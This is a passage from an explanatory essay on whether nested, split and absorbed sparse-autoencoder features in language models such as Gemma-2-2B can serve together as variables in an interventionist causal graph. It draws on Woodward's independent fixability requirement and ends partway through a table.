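# Whether nested, split and absorbed features can serve as variables in one causal graph

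## Causal graphs built from features, and what interventionism asks of their variables

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers often present their findings as a causal graph, in which each node stands for a feature (roughly, a concept that the network represents) and each arrow for the influence of one feature on another. Features can overlap in meaning. For example, a language model may have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", which itself starts with S. Philosophers disagree about whether variables related in this way can appear as causes in the same graph, and the same question arises for graphs of features.

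The pair comes from *A is for Absorption* (2024), in which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied how language models identify the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, so that the correct continuation was that word's first letter. After "short", the model should output S. It might do so because it has represented the word as one that starts with S, or because it has represented it as the word "short". Changing one of these features while leaving the other alone would help decide between the two explanations, but part of that experiment seems to make no sense, because the word "short" always starts with S. This raises the question of whether both features can still be causes in one graph.

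### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, its activation vector, which successive layers update. Single entries in the list rarely match a concept that people would recognise. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have entries, and does so by giving each concept a direction in the space of vectors and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions, in two steps:

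$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

Training sets the numbers in the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that turns many of the encoder's results into zeros. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, which is the name for a single learned unit of the autoencoder. The entry $z_i$ is that latent's coefficient on the input, and the latent fires when the coefficient is above zero. Each latent also has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction, $d_i$. The decoder formula therefore amounts to

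$$\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

If only two latents fire on a word, with coefficients 3 and 2, the reconstruction is $3d_1 + 2d_2$ plus a constant vector.

Researchers choose the number of latents, called the dictionary width, and usually make it far larger than the number of entries in $x$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million latents for the activations of GPT-4. The width affects which concepts appear, because a wider dictionary often has several specific latents where a narrower one has a single general latent (feature splitting).

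With so many directions to draw on, an autoencoder could reconstruct the same vector in countless ways, and training has to favour the ways that use few latents. One method is to add a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error, so that training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The second term is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a number $\lambda$, and raising $\lambda$ increases sparsity but reduces accuracy. Autoencoders of this kind usually take $\sigma$ to be the ReLU rule, which replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest results and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. Gao and colleagues preferred TopK partly because the penalty also shrinks the coefficients of latents that should fire. Some designs use both rules. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which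 concerns autoencoders for vision models, applies ReLU first and then TopK. Under either rule, training favors describing "short" with one latent rather than two, which leads to feature absorption, where a general latent does not fire on some of the cases it should cover.

After training, a researcher looks at the inputs on which a latent fires and gives it a concept label such as "starts with S". The label is a hypothesis about the latent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that people in the field use "feature" for both the latent and the concept. They recommend the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, the internal item that carries information, and its content, what that item represents in the world. A latent can match its label imperfectly. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent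 that seemed to detect initial S but had an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 counts both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

### Feature graphs and ablation

A feature graph has latents as its nodes, and its edges estimate the effect of one latent on another or on the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such graphs by writing each activation vector as

$$x = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(x),$$

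where $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The error matters in practice. It made up between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in their case, and when Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions of their largest autoencoder into GPT-4 without any correction, the model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the compute. Once the error is back in the sum, though, the right-hand side equals $x$ exactly, and replacing $x$ with it changes nothing about how the model behaves. Marks and colleagues could therefore treat the coefficients as intermediate steps in the model's own computation, with the error terms as extra nodes.

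Researchers test the influence of a latent by ablation: they set its coefficient to zero and measure what changes downstream. Everything else in the sum stays as it was, so the activation vector becomes

$$x' = x - z_i d_i .$$

They then run the remaining layers from $x'$ and compare some number $m$ with its value in the undisturbed run:

$$\text{effect} = m(x') - m(x).$$

To measure an effect on the output, Chanin and colleagues defined $m$ as the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. To test an edge between two latents, a researcher can use the later latent's coefficient as $m$. If that coefficient does not change when the earlier latent is removed, the test provides no evidence of an edge on that input.

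Under this formula, the other latents in the same autoencoder keep their coefficients, because the procedure does not run the encoder again on $x'$. The size of the subtraction depends on $z_i$, so ablating a latent that is not firing does nothing, even if its concept label would lead one to expect an effect.

A model has too many latents to test each one in a separate run, so researchers estimate most effects from gradients and keep only the nodes and edges whose estimated effect passes a threshold. Marks and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of its performance, whereas a graph of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison favors the smaller graphs a little, because they also contain error nodes, and a single error node can carry a lot of information. In one hand-annotated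 graph, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of a clause that separates subject from verb, and the rest promote the matching verb form.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, calculate their edges directly. They use transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict the output of a network component from its input, and they freeze parts of the model so that features affect one another linearly on a given prompt. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ then has the weight

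$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the source's coefficient times a fixed connection strength, and the input to each feature is the sum of the edges that lead into it. A calculation of this kind describes a simplified stand-in for the model, so Ameisen and colleagues went back to the original, pushed its activations along particular features' directions, and checked whether other features moved as the graph predicted. They mostly did, with some deviations. The library that *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents has made the same procedure available for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and a user can set a feature to any value at all, according to the library's documentation, PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*.

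### Direct causes, relative to a set of variables

These tests presuppose a view of what a cause is. The theory that fits them best is interventionism, which holds that one variable causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. Most of the theory explains what counts as the right way. Low air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and a storm, so turning the barometer's dial by hand does not bring on a storm. Turning the dial is the kind of change the theory requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention must override the variable's usual causes, affect the outcome only through that variable, and not be correlated with any other cause of the outcome. A drug trial breaks the second condition if patients recover because a doctor has paid attention to them.

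The philosopher James Woodward used this notion to define a direct cause in *Making Things Happen* (2003), the starting point for most later discussion. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) restate his definition in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*: C is a direct cause of E, relative to a set of variables V, if and only if some possible intervention on C changes E while further interventions hold every other variable in V fixed.

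An example from genetics shows what holding variables fixed accomplishes. Gene 1 produces a trait. Gene 2 can also produce it, but is active exactly when gene 1 is inactive. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be 1 when the corresponding gene is active and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be 1 when the trait is present and 0 otherwise. Then $G_2 = 1 - G_1$, and $T = 1$ whenever either gene is active.

| Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Trait | How the combination comes about |
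|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | the normal organism |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | a geneticist inactivates gene 1, and gene 2 responds |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | a geneticist inactivates both |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | a geneticist activates gene 2 alongside gene 1 |

When a geneticist inactivates gene 1, gene 2 compensates and the trait doesn't change. If she disables gene 2 first, it can't compensate, and inactivating gene 1 makes the trait disappear. Gene 1 is therefore a direct cause of the trait relative to the set of three variables. The trait would have persisted if she had held gene 2 active, at 1, but Woodward's definition requires a change at only one setting of the other variables. Relative to the smaller set that omits gene 2, gene 1 is not a direct cause, because gene 2 isn't held fixed and can compensate.

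The same thing can happen in a network when a researcher ablates one latent and a later one compensates. The output may not change, even though the first latent has a direct effect on it. To test for a direct edge, the researcher also has to hold the latents in between at fixed values.

### Why the variables must be independently fixable

The geneticist could bring about all four rows of the table. Woodward later made this a requirement on sets of variables, called independent fixability, under which interventions must be able to produce every combination of the variables' values. Twenty binary variables have more than a million combinations. The requirement exists because the definition of a direct cause goes wrong in two ways without it.

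One problem with dropping independent fixability is that variables can then pass the test for a direct cause without being causes. Suppose one variable is a room's temperature and another is whether the room is below freezing. Warming the room from 15°F to 50°F changes the second variable, and the set contains no other variables to hold fixed, so temperature passes the test for a direct cause of the room's being below freezing. But being at 15°F is one way of being below freezing, so the dependence comes from meaning and arithmetic, not causation. Independent fixability excludes the pair because nobody can produce a room that is at 15°F and not below freezing.

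The other is that it misses causes that do exist. Suppose a graph has one variable for whether a pot of soil contains water, another for whether it contains H₂O, and a third for whether the plant in it survives. To test whether water is a direct cause of survival, an experimenter would have to vary the water while holding the H₂O fixed, which is impossible because they are the same substance. The test for H₂O fails for the same reason. Relative to this set of variables, neither counts as a direct cause of survival, though removing either one would restore the right answer.

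The two variables in the water case are the same thing under two names, but distinct variables can also be impossible to set independently. Higher-level facts supervene on lower-level ones when fixing the lower-level facts necessarily fixes the higher-level ones. Many believe that mental states supervene on brain states in this way. If so, no one can change a person's mental state while holding the underlying physical state constant, and Gebharter and Sekatskaya conclude that a set satisfying independent fixability cannot contain both. Philosophers disagree about whether graphs with such variables must meet this requirement, and Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, had already argued that critics were holding the wrong things fixed.

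These philosophers were not writing about network features, but their requirement is easy to apply to the two word features if we treat them for now as facts about a token. Three of the four combinations are possible. "Short" has both features, "sun" has only the initial S, and "dog" has neither. The fourth, the word "short" without an initial S, is impossible, so the pair fails the requirement.

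Unlike water and H₂O, these two variables can be varied separately to some extent. An experimenter can hold "is the word short" at 0 and vary the initial S by going from "dog" to "sun". She can also hold the initial S at 1 and vary "is the word short" by going from "sun" to "short". Each variable can therefore be changed at some setting of the other, which is enough to apply Woodward's definition to both. However, she cannot remove the initial S while keeping the word "short", and that comparison would have shown why the model outputs S for this word in particular.

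Adding more subcases to the graph makes the problem worse. If every word that starts with S has its own variable, alongside the general one, then fixing all the specific variables determines whether the token starts with S. Whatever their values, the general variable can't be changed independently. The specific variables are constrained too, because a token that starts with S and is none of the other S words must be the remaining one. So when a graph includes a general concept and all its subcases, none of these variables can be changed while the others are held fixed, as with water and H₂O.

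### Impossible combinations and unobserved ones

Independent fixability depends on which combinations of values interventions could produce, including combinations that never occur in the data. In the genetic example, no untouched organism has both genes inactive, but the geneticist can produce one by disabling both. Similarly, if every document in some collection that mentions a particular American tax form is in English, anyone who knows French can still write a French document that mentions it. But nobody can write the word "short" with a different first letter, because it would then be a different word.

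*Interventionism*, a short paper critical of Woodward's theory, quotes him as counting an intervention as possible if it is "logically or conceptually possible" for something to meet the conditions for one. An intervention can therefore count as possible even if it is impractical, and sometimes even if it is physically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Perhaps no physical process could alter the moon's pull without disturbing the oceans in some other way. Newtonian theory still gives a definite answer about what the tides would do if the pull were different, and for Woodward this is enough. A variable whose values are "lizard", "kitten" and "raven" is different, because no one has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a particular raven into a kitten, so a theory has nothing to calculate.

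*Interventionism* objects that logical possibility is too weak a standard. It is logically possible for epilepsy to follow every time someone intervenes to administer contraceptive pills, so the definition, read literally, would make the pills a cause of epilepsy. This is a fair complaint about the wording, and it suggests that the definition should depend on what would in fact happen under an intervention. But that change does not help with forbidden combinations, because if logical possibility already rules out "short" without an initial S, a stricter standard will too.

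Interpretability research does not always distinguish combinations that are impossible from those that are merely absent from the data. Chanin and colleagues call one feature the parent of another if the parent fires every time the child does. This is true of "starts with S" and "short", but it would be equally true of the English documents and the tax form. In their toy experiments, as with the tax form, the missing combination is possible. They made artificial activation vectors by adding up four perpendicular directions, and arranged the sampling so that feature 1 appeared only together with feature 0. The vector for feature 1 alone never occurred in that training data, but it is a valid vector, and in a variant of the experiment they let feature 1 appear without its parent 5 percent of the time. No such variant is possible for "short", because the word always starts with S.

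Latents complicate this further because their coefficients are just numbers. A researcher can set the "short" latent to 5 and the "starts with S" latent to 0, and the decoder will return a vector. Some versions of interventionism, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl's, would count this as an intervention because they define intervening as assigning a value, whether or not any process in the world could have produced it. By that standard, any combination of values for two latents in the same autoencoder is allowed. Someone who reads the graph's nodes as concepts will reply that the researcher has only changed two numbers, and that the resulting vector cannot represent the word "short" without its S, since no such word exists.

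## How nesting, splitting and absorption make features depend on one another

Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for "short" fires instead. A word can't be "short" without beginning with S, but the "short" latent usually fires without the initial-S latent. Whether latents can share a causal graph depends partly on which combinations of activations occur in practice and on what prevents the others.

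### Which combinations go missing

Nesting, splitting and absorption are easiest to compare when each latent is a binary variable that equals 1 if the latent fires and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Lin and colleagues define all three by the sets of inputs on which latents fire (*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, 2026).

A child latent is nested in a parent latent if the parent fires on every input where the child fires, as when a "mammal" latent fires only where an "animal" latent does. In feature splitting, several latents of a larger dictionary divide up the inputs of one broad latent from a smaller dictionary, with little overlap. If the broad latent has no counterpart in the larger dictionary, the only dependence left is that the narrower latents rarely fire together. In feature absorption, nesting fails because the parent doesn't fire on some of the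 child's inputs, where the child latent contributes the parent's direction instead. If this happens on all of the child's inputs, the absorption is complete and the two latents never fire together.

| Parent latent | Child latent | Nesting | Complete absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | occurs | occurs |
| 1 | 0 | occurs | occurs |
| 1 | 1 | occurs | forbidden |
| 0 | 1 | forbidden | occurs |

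When one latent stands for a general concept and another for a subcase, nesting rules out the subcase latent firing without the general one, while absorption rules out the two firing together. Knowing which concepts the latents stand for therefore doesn't tell us which combination is missing.

More combinations are impossible when a dictionary keeps a parent alongside children that are exclusive (no two apply at once) and exhaustive (one always applies when the parent does). For example, a word that starts with the letter L starts with either an uppercase or a lowercase L. If the latents for the parent and these two children matched their labels perfectly, only three of the eight on/off combinations could occur.

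| Starts with L | Uppercase L | Lowercase L | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, any other word |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes, "London" |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes, "lamp" |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no, the L would have no case |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no, the L would have both cases |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no, an uppercase L is still an L |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no, a lowercase L is still an L |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no, for both of these reasons |

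Any two possible rows differ in at least two columns, so changing a single variable in a possible row always produces an impossible one. With $n$ such children, only $n + 1$ of the $2^{n+1}$ combinations are possible, or 11 of 2,048 for ten children.

If both children absorbed the parent completely, the parent latent would never fire, and the result would be an ordinary split. Chanin and colleagues therefore treat absorption as a harmful form of splitting, in which the general latent remains and still looks like a detector for the whole concept.

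### Where the dependence comes from

A combination can fail to occur because of what the labels mean, the data the model reads, or the encoder that turns activation vectors into coefficients. Only the first makes a combination logically impossible. A combination missing for either of the other reasons might appear on new text or in a retrained autoencoder.

Even the logical part of the dependence varies with how carefully a researcher words the labels. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes absorption as learning "animal-except-dog" and "dog" where the true features are "animal" and "dog". If the first learned feature is labeled "animal", an input can't be a dog without being an animal, but if it is accurately labeled "animal except dog", no input can fit both labels. More accurate labels therefore change which combination is impossible without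 making every combination possible.

The encoder matters because it computes both coefficients from the same activation vector. Let $p$ and $c$ be the amounts of the parent's and the child's direction in that vector. An encoder that absorbs the parent computes

$$z_{\text{parent}} = \max(0,\; p - c), \qquad z_{\text{child}} = \max(0,\; c).$$

When $p$ and $c$ are both 1, the parent's coefficient is 0 and the child's is 1. If the vector contained twice as much of the parent's direction, both coefficients would be 1 and both latents would fire. This encoder therefore rules out joint firing only while the model produces vectors with equal amounts of the parent's and child's directions. In general, if two ReLU latents have encoder directions that are not parallel, then for any pair of coefficients, some vector produces it. Larger groups of latents have less freedom, because a dictionary usually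 has far more latents than the vector has entries.

TopK encoders impose a stricter limit, since no vector can make more than $k$ latents fire. Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured the effect of this limit in 36 public dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, half of them ReLU and half TopK. They ran the dictionaries on 168,964 vocabulary tokens in the first-letter task and picked out the tokens on which a child latent fired and its parent did not. In the TopK dictionaries with $k = 20$, the parent's score before selection was positive on 85 to 96 percent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent. So the parent usually responded, but at least 20 other latents scored higher. At $k = 80$ and above, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, well outside the top $k$.

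Nesting in the same dictionaries seems to come mostly from the data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted one latent as nested under a broader one if the broader one fired on at least 70 percent of the narrower one's tokens. The encoder directions of such pairs were nearly perpendicular, so the directions could not explain the overlap.

In some of these pairs, the child latent's concept was a kind of the parent's. The latents for Reuters and CNN, for instance, were both nested under one for news media. To see how common this was, the researchers had a language model write a rule for each latent, then checked on new tokens whether the child's rule described a special case of the broader latent's rule. The share of pairs that passed was 70 percent when the broader latent fired on fewer than 1 percent of tokens, but 3 percent when it fired on more than 10 percent. Since 87 percent of child latents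 were nested under one of these very broad latents, most of the nesting in these dictionaries has little to do with one concept being a kind of another.

### A toy case with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to say what an autoencoder has got wrong. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by building artificial vectors from four known features. The features had perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, and each vector was the sum of the directions of the features present in it. Feature 0 was present in 25 percent of the vectors and each of the others in 5 percent. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million of these vectors, using the ordinary sparsity penalty.

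When the four features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each. The researchers then let feature 1 occur only with feature 0, keeping feature 1's overall frequency at 5 percent, and trained again.

| Latent | Fires when | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | feature 0 |
| Child | feature 1 is present | feature 0 plus feature 1 |
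| The other two | their own feature is present | their own feature |

The parent latent still has exactly the right decoder direction, but its encoder does not activate it when the child feature is present. The child latent has the right encoder and a decoder direction that contains both features. Checking only the parent's decoder, or only the inputs on which the parent fires most strongly, would not reveal the problem.

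Crowding cannot explain the result, because the four features had 50 dimensions available. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise states that a hierarchy and a sparsity penalty are mathematically sufficient to produce this result, even if every feature has its own direction in the model.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Because the sparsity penalty charges for the sum of the coefficients, autoencoders trained with it usually keep each decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the coefficients and lengthen the directions to compensate. Write $f_0$ and $f_1$ for the directions of the parent and child features. An input that contains the child is then $f_0 + f_1$, and two latents that each represent one feature reconstruct it as

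$$1 \cdot f_0 + 1 \cdot f_1, \qquad \text{cost } 1 + 1 = 2.$$

An absorbing child latent has the decoder direction $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives it length 1. It reconstructs the same input alone:

$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{f_0 + f_1}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{cost } \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty decides between them. In the toy data, 20 percent of the inputs contain the parent without the child and cost 1 under either scheme, and 5 percent contain both. The average costs for the two features are

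$$\text{separate: } 0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$$

$$\text{absorbed: } 0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1.41 \approx 0.27.$$

Absorption saves about a tenth of the penalty on this family and costs nothing in accuracy.

Training changes the weights gradually, so it also matters whether the steps in between are cheaper. Suppose the child latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction and the parent latent supplies the remaining $1 - \delta$. An input with both features then costs

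$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the penalty. The proof that Chanin and colleagues published has the same structure but lets the child's decoder direction grow longer, so that a fully absorbed input costs 1 and the average falls to 0.25.

The argument depends on the hierarchy, in which the child never occurs without the parent. If the child could occur alone, an absorbing latent would add the parent's direction to the reconstruction of inputs that do not contain the parent, and the parent latent could not cancel the error because its coefficient cannot be negative. In the variant where the child sometimes occurred alone, training reached a compromise between absorption and separate coding. When both features were present, the child latent had a coefficient of 1.05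 and the parent latent had 0.67, whereas separate coding would have given each a coefficient of 1.

Another form of partial absorption appeared when the magnitude of the parent feature varied. A fully absorbing latent writes the two features in a fixed ratio, so it cannot represent an input with slightly more or less of the parent. On an input with both features at magnitude 1, the child latent had a coefficient of 1.27 and the parent latent had 0.22. These sum to 1.49, which is what the formula gives when the child latent has absorbed about 78 percent of the parent's direction. When the parent feature's magnitude dropped to 0.75, the parent latent turned off because the child latent already supplied enough of the parent feature.

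Partial absorption can't be detected from a table that records only whether each latent fires, because the parent and child latents fire together, which full absorption rules out. But the parent's coefficient still depends on the child. It falls from 1 to 0.22 when the child appears, even though the amount of the parent feature has not changed.

TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, but they limit how many latents can be active. Chanin and colleagues again found clear absorption in a version with 12 features and an average of two active latents per input. Using one latent for both parent and child frees another to represent a different feature, which improves the reconstruction.

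Shi and colleagues caution that the proof only compares solutions within one family, with perpendicular features of equal magnitude, and doesn't show that the best possible autoencoder absorbs. They are right, but the toy autoencoders were free to learn other solutions and still learned to absorb.

A separate group, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses the word "absorption" for nearly the reverse, a family whose children lose their latents to the parent. In their model each child's direction is a shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of its own with length $\alpha$, and the penalty charges $\lambda$ for each latent that fires. If $k$ children are present at once, coding them separately costs $\lambda k$. Coding them all with one parent latent costs $\lambda$, plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$ for the lost details. The parent latent is at least as cheap when

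$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

With two children present and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. There is no threshold when only one child is present, because the parent latent then saves nothing and still loses the detail. A token is only one word, so this mechanism would not remove the latent for "short". Where such a collapse does happen, it forbids no combination of latents, but a graph built from them has no nodes for the children.

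### Splitting in language models

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. For example, in a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found one latent that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase L and another that fires on tokens starting with an uppercase L.

They detected such splits with probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from an activation vector, and a k-sparse probe does the same from the coefficients of only $k$ latents. Adding a second latent should help a great deal if the concept has split, but little if one latent covers the whole concept. The researchers raised $k$ one step at a time and counted a split whenever the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. For L, the score rose by about 0.08 when they added the second latent and by less than 0.01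 at each later step. For N, it hardly rose. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works about as well, and that sparser dictionaries split more letters.

Chanin and colleagues do not consider a split like this a problem, since a researcher can easily identify both latents and use them together. The split is also fairly harmless in a causal graph that leaves out the parent, because either latent can be switched on or off while the other is at 0, even though the two cannot be active together.

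Most splits are less tidy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took the set of tokens on which a letter's main latents fired in a dictionary with 4,000 latents. They then searched a dictionary with 65,000 latents for fragments, meaning latents for which at least half of the tokens they fired on were in that set. When an average of 40 latents fired on each token, the median letter had 579 fragments. Together they covered 75 percent of the set, and about 1.9 of them fired on each token they covered. These fragments are neither exhaustive nor exclusive, so the strict pattern of three possible combinations out of eight is an idealization. A real family allows more combinations, and it is harder to say exactly which ones are missing.

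The fragments also need not be meaningful subcases. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of a latent that fires on "bank" in both senses. It might split into "investment bank" and "river bank", which would be an improvement, or into detectors for the token "bank" in any context. Shi and colleagues describe a more worrying demonstration by Makelov and colleagues, who generated data from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. The training objective can therefore favor splitting even if the data contain no finer categories. Makelov and colleagues also found that a binary fact about word position in GPT-2 small was spread over at least ten latents, which fired on small and mostly separate sets of prompts with no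 apparent meaning. Nothing about the labels of those latents would explain why they hardly ever fire together.

### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption in a real model, a researcher has to know when a parent latent ought to have fired. Chanin and colleagues used a linear probe on the full activation vector as the standard. They first found the main latent or latents for each letter with the k-sparse test. Then they collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of those main latents were silent, and estimated the effect of ablating each of the other latents. They counted a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect met two conditions: its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction, and its effect exceeded the runner-up's by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

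$$\frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens of the letter that the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

The cosine threshold of 0.025 is very low, but latents that only weakly resemble the probe can still matter. The "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on the word "short", its coefficient is about five times the main latent's usual one, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it also sharply lowers the model's score for the letter S. The threshold mainly saves computation by excluding irrelevant latents before the ablations, and the researchers say almost any value between 0 and 0.05 would work. For the lead over the runner-up, they give a range of 0.5 to 3.0.

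By design, the measure does not count absorption when several latents share the parent's direction, or when the parent fires weakly, as it did in the toy experiments with partial absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating a latent at the word itself has little effect. For these reasons, Chanin and colleagues consider their rates underestimates. Shi and colleagues are less sure how to interpret the rates, because nobody has estimated the measure's false positive rate and all the tests concern first letters.

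With those limits, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and smaller sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Average rates reached about 0.35. They rose with the dictionary's width and sparsity, varied widely between letters, and showed no clear trend across layers. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, a later benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents worsened absorption in all but one of the seven designs compared, although the wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better. Narrower dictionaries have a different problem, called hedging, in which one latent merges several features that tend to occur together.

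The 2026 measurements by Zhang, Lin and colleagues show the effect of sparsity on absorption more clearly. They replaced the ablation step with a simpler condition, that another latent supply at least 40 percent of the letter's direction in the activation vector. Absorption was still common in wide, very sparse dictionaries, averaging between 22 and 32 percent in TopK dictionaries with 65,000 latents when 20 to 40 fired per token. It was nearly absent from denser ones, averaging at most 2.4 percent in every TopK dictionary where 160 or more latents fired per token.

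The absorption rate in the ReLU dictionaries never exceeded 7.8 percent, but part of that result is misleading because some of these dictionaries lacked proper letter latents, which left little to be absorbed. In ReLU dictionaries with fewer than about 50 latents firing per token, the supposed letter latents fired on as little as 9 percent of the letter's tokens, and no other latent had taken over the rest.

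### How sparsity changes the dependence

Features do not necessarily become more independent when there is less absorption. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared three 65,000-latent TopK dictionaries that differed in how many latents could fire on each token. For each letter, they treated the main latents as the parent and any other latents with at least half of their tokens in that letter as children.

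| | 40 latents fire | 160 latents fire | 640 latents fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the parent fires when a child does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a child fires | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Share of the main parent latent's tokens that start with the letter | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

In the sparsest dictionary, the child often fires without the parent. At 160 latents the pair is close to nested, and the child now rarely fires without the parent. At 640 the parent fires nearly every time the child does, but only because it fires on so many other tokens. It fires on at least half the tokens starting with each of about nine different letters, so the label "starts with S" no longer fits. For the same language model, then, whether a graph contains absorbed or nested features can depend on a setting the researcher chose before training.

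The second row of this table also measures absorption, because it shows how often a child fires without its parent, which cannot happen under complete nesting. Across the TopK dictionaries, this measure correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based one. No dictionary in the table exactly matches either ideal pattern. Even in the sparsest one, the parent fires 41 percent of the time when a child does, so joint firing is less common than complete nesting requires but still happens often.

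Absorbing latents are often not subcases of the parent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 of the dictionaries, and none of them lay under its parent, even by the lenient 70 percent standard. About half of the tokens they fired on did not start with the parent's letter. In one dictionary with 4,000 latents, the main S latent missed 682 test tokens, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responds to the fragment "st" and also fires on "estanding". Its label does not imply an initial S, so it can fire without contradiction while the S latent is off.

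The researchers also made the reverse comparison, from concepts to latents, and found that nested concepts rarely had latents nested in the same way. They took 58,104 combinations of a dictionary and a nested pair of concepts, such as words that start with "st" and words that start with "s". For each concept, they picked the most specific latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the concept's tokens. In 39 percent of cases, both concepts led to the same latent, as "wa" and "w" did in one example. In 29 percent, they led to two latents of which neither contained the other. The latents were nested in the same way as the concepts in only 0.8 percent of cases.

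## The view that overlapping features may not share a causal graph

Some philosophers hold that variables may share a causal graph only if they satisfy independent fixability, meaning that each can be set to any of its values whatever values the others take. On this view, a graph with nodes for both "starts with S" and the word "short" is badly built. Testing for a direct cause involves holding the other variables fixed, which is impossible if one of them has to change with the variable being tested. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) give the example of a person who may say "hello" and may say it loudly. They call it "meaningless" to set "says hello" to 0 and "says hello loudly" to 1.

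Their way of writing causal models shows why this matters. Each effect has an equation, which must give its value for every combination of values of the other variables. If a forest fire starts whenever lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match, the equation is

$$\text{Fire} = \max(\text{Lightning}, \text{Match}).$$

According to Halpern and Hitchcock, once the modeler has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. For example, someone could in principle bring about each of the four combinations of lightning and match and see whether the forest burns.

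Suppose instead that the effect is whether a network outputs L when prompted for a word's first letter, and the possible causes are "starts with L" and "uppercase L".

| Starts with L | Uppercase L | Example | Network outputs L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "dog" | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | "lamp" | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | "London" | 1 |
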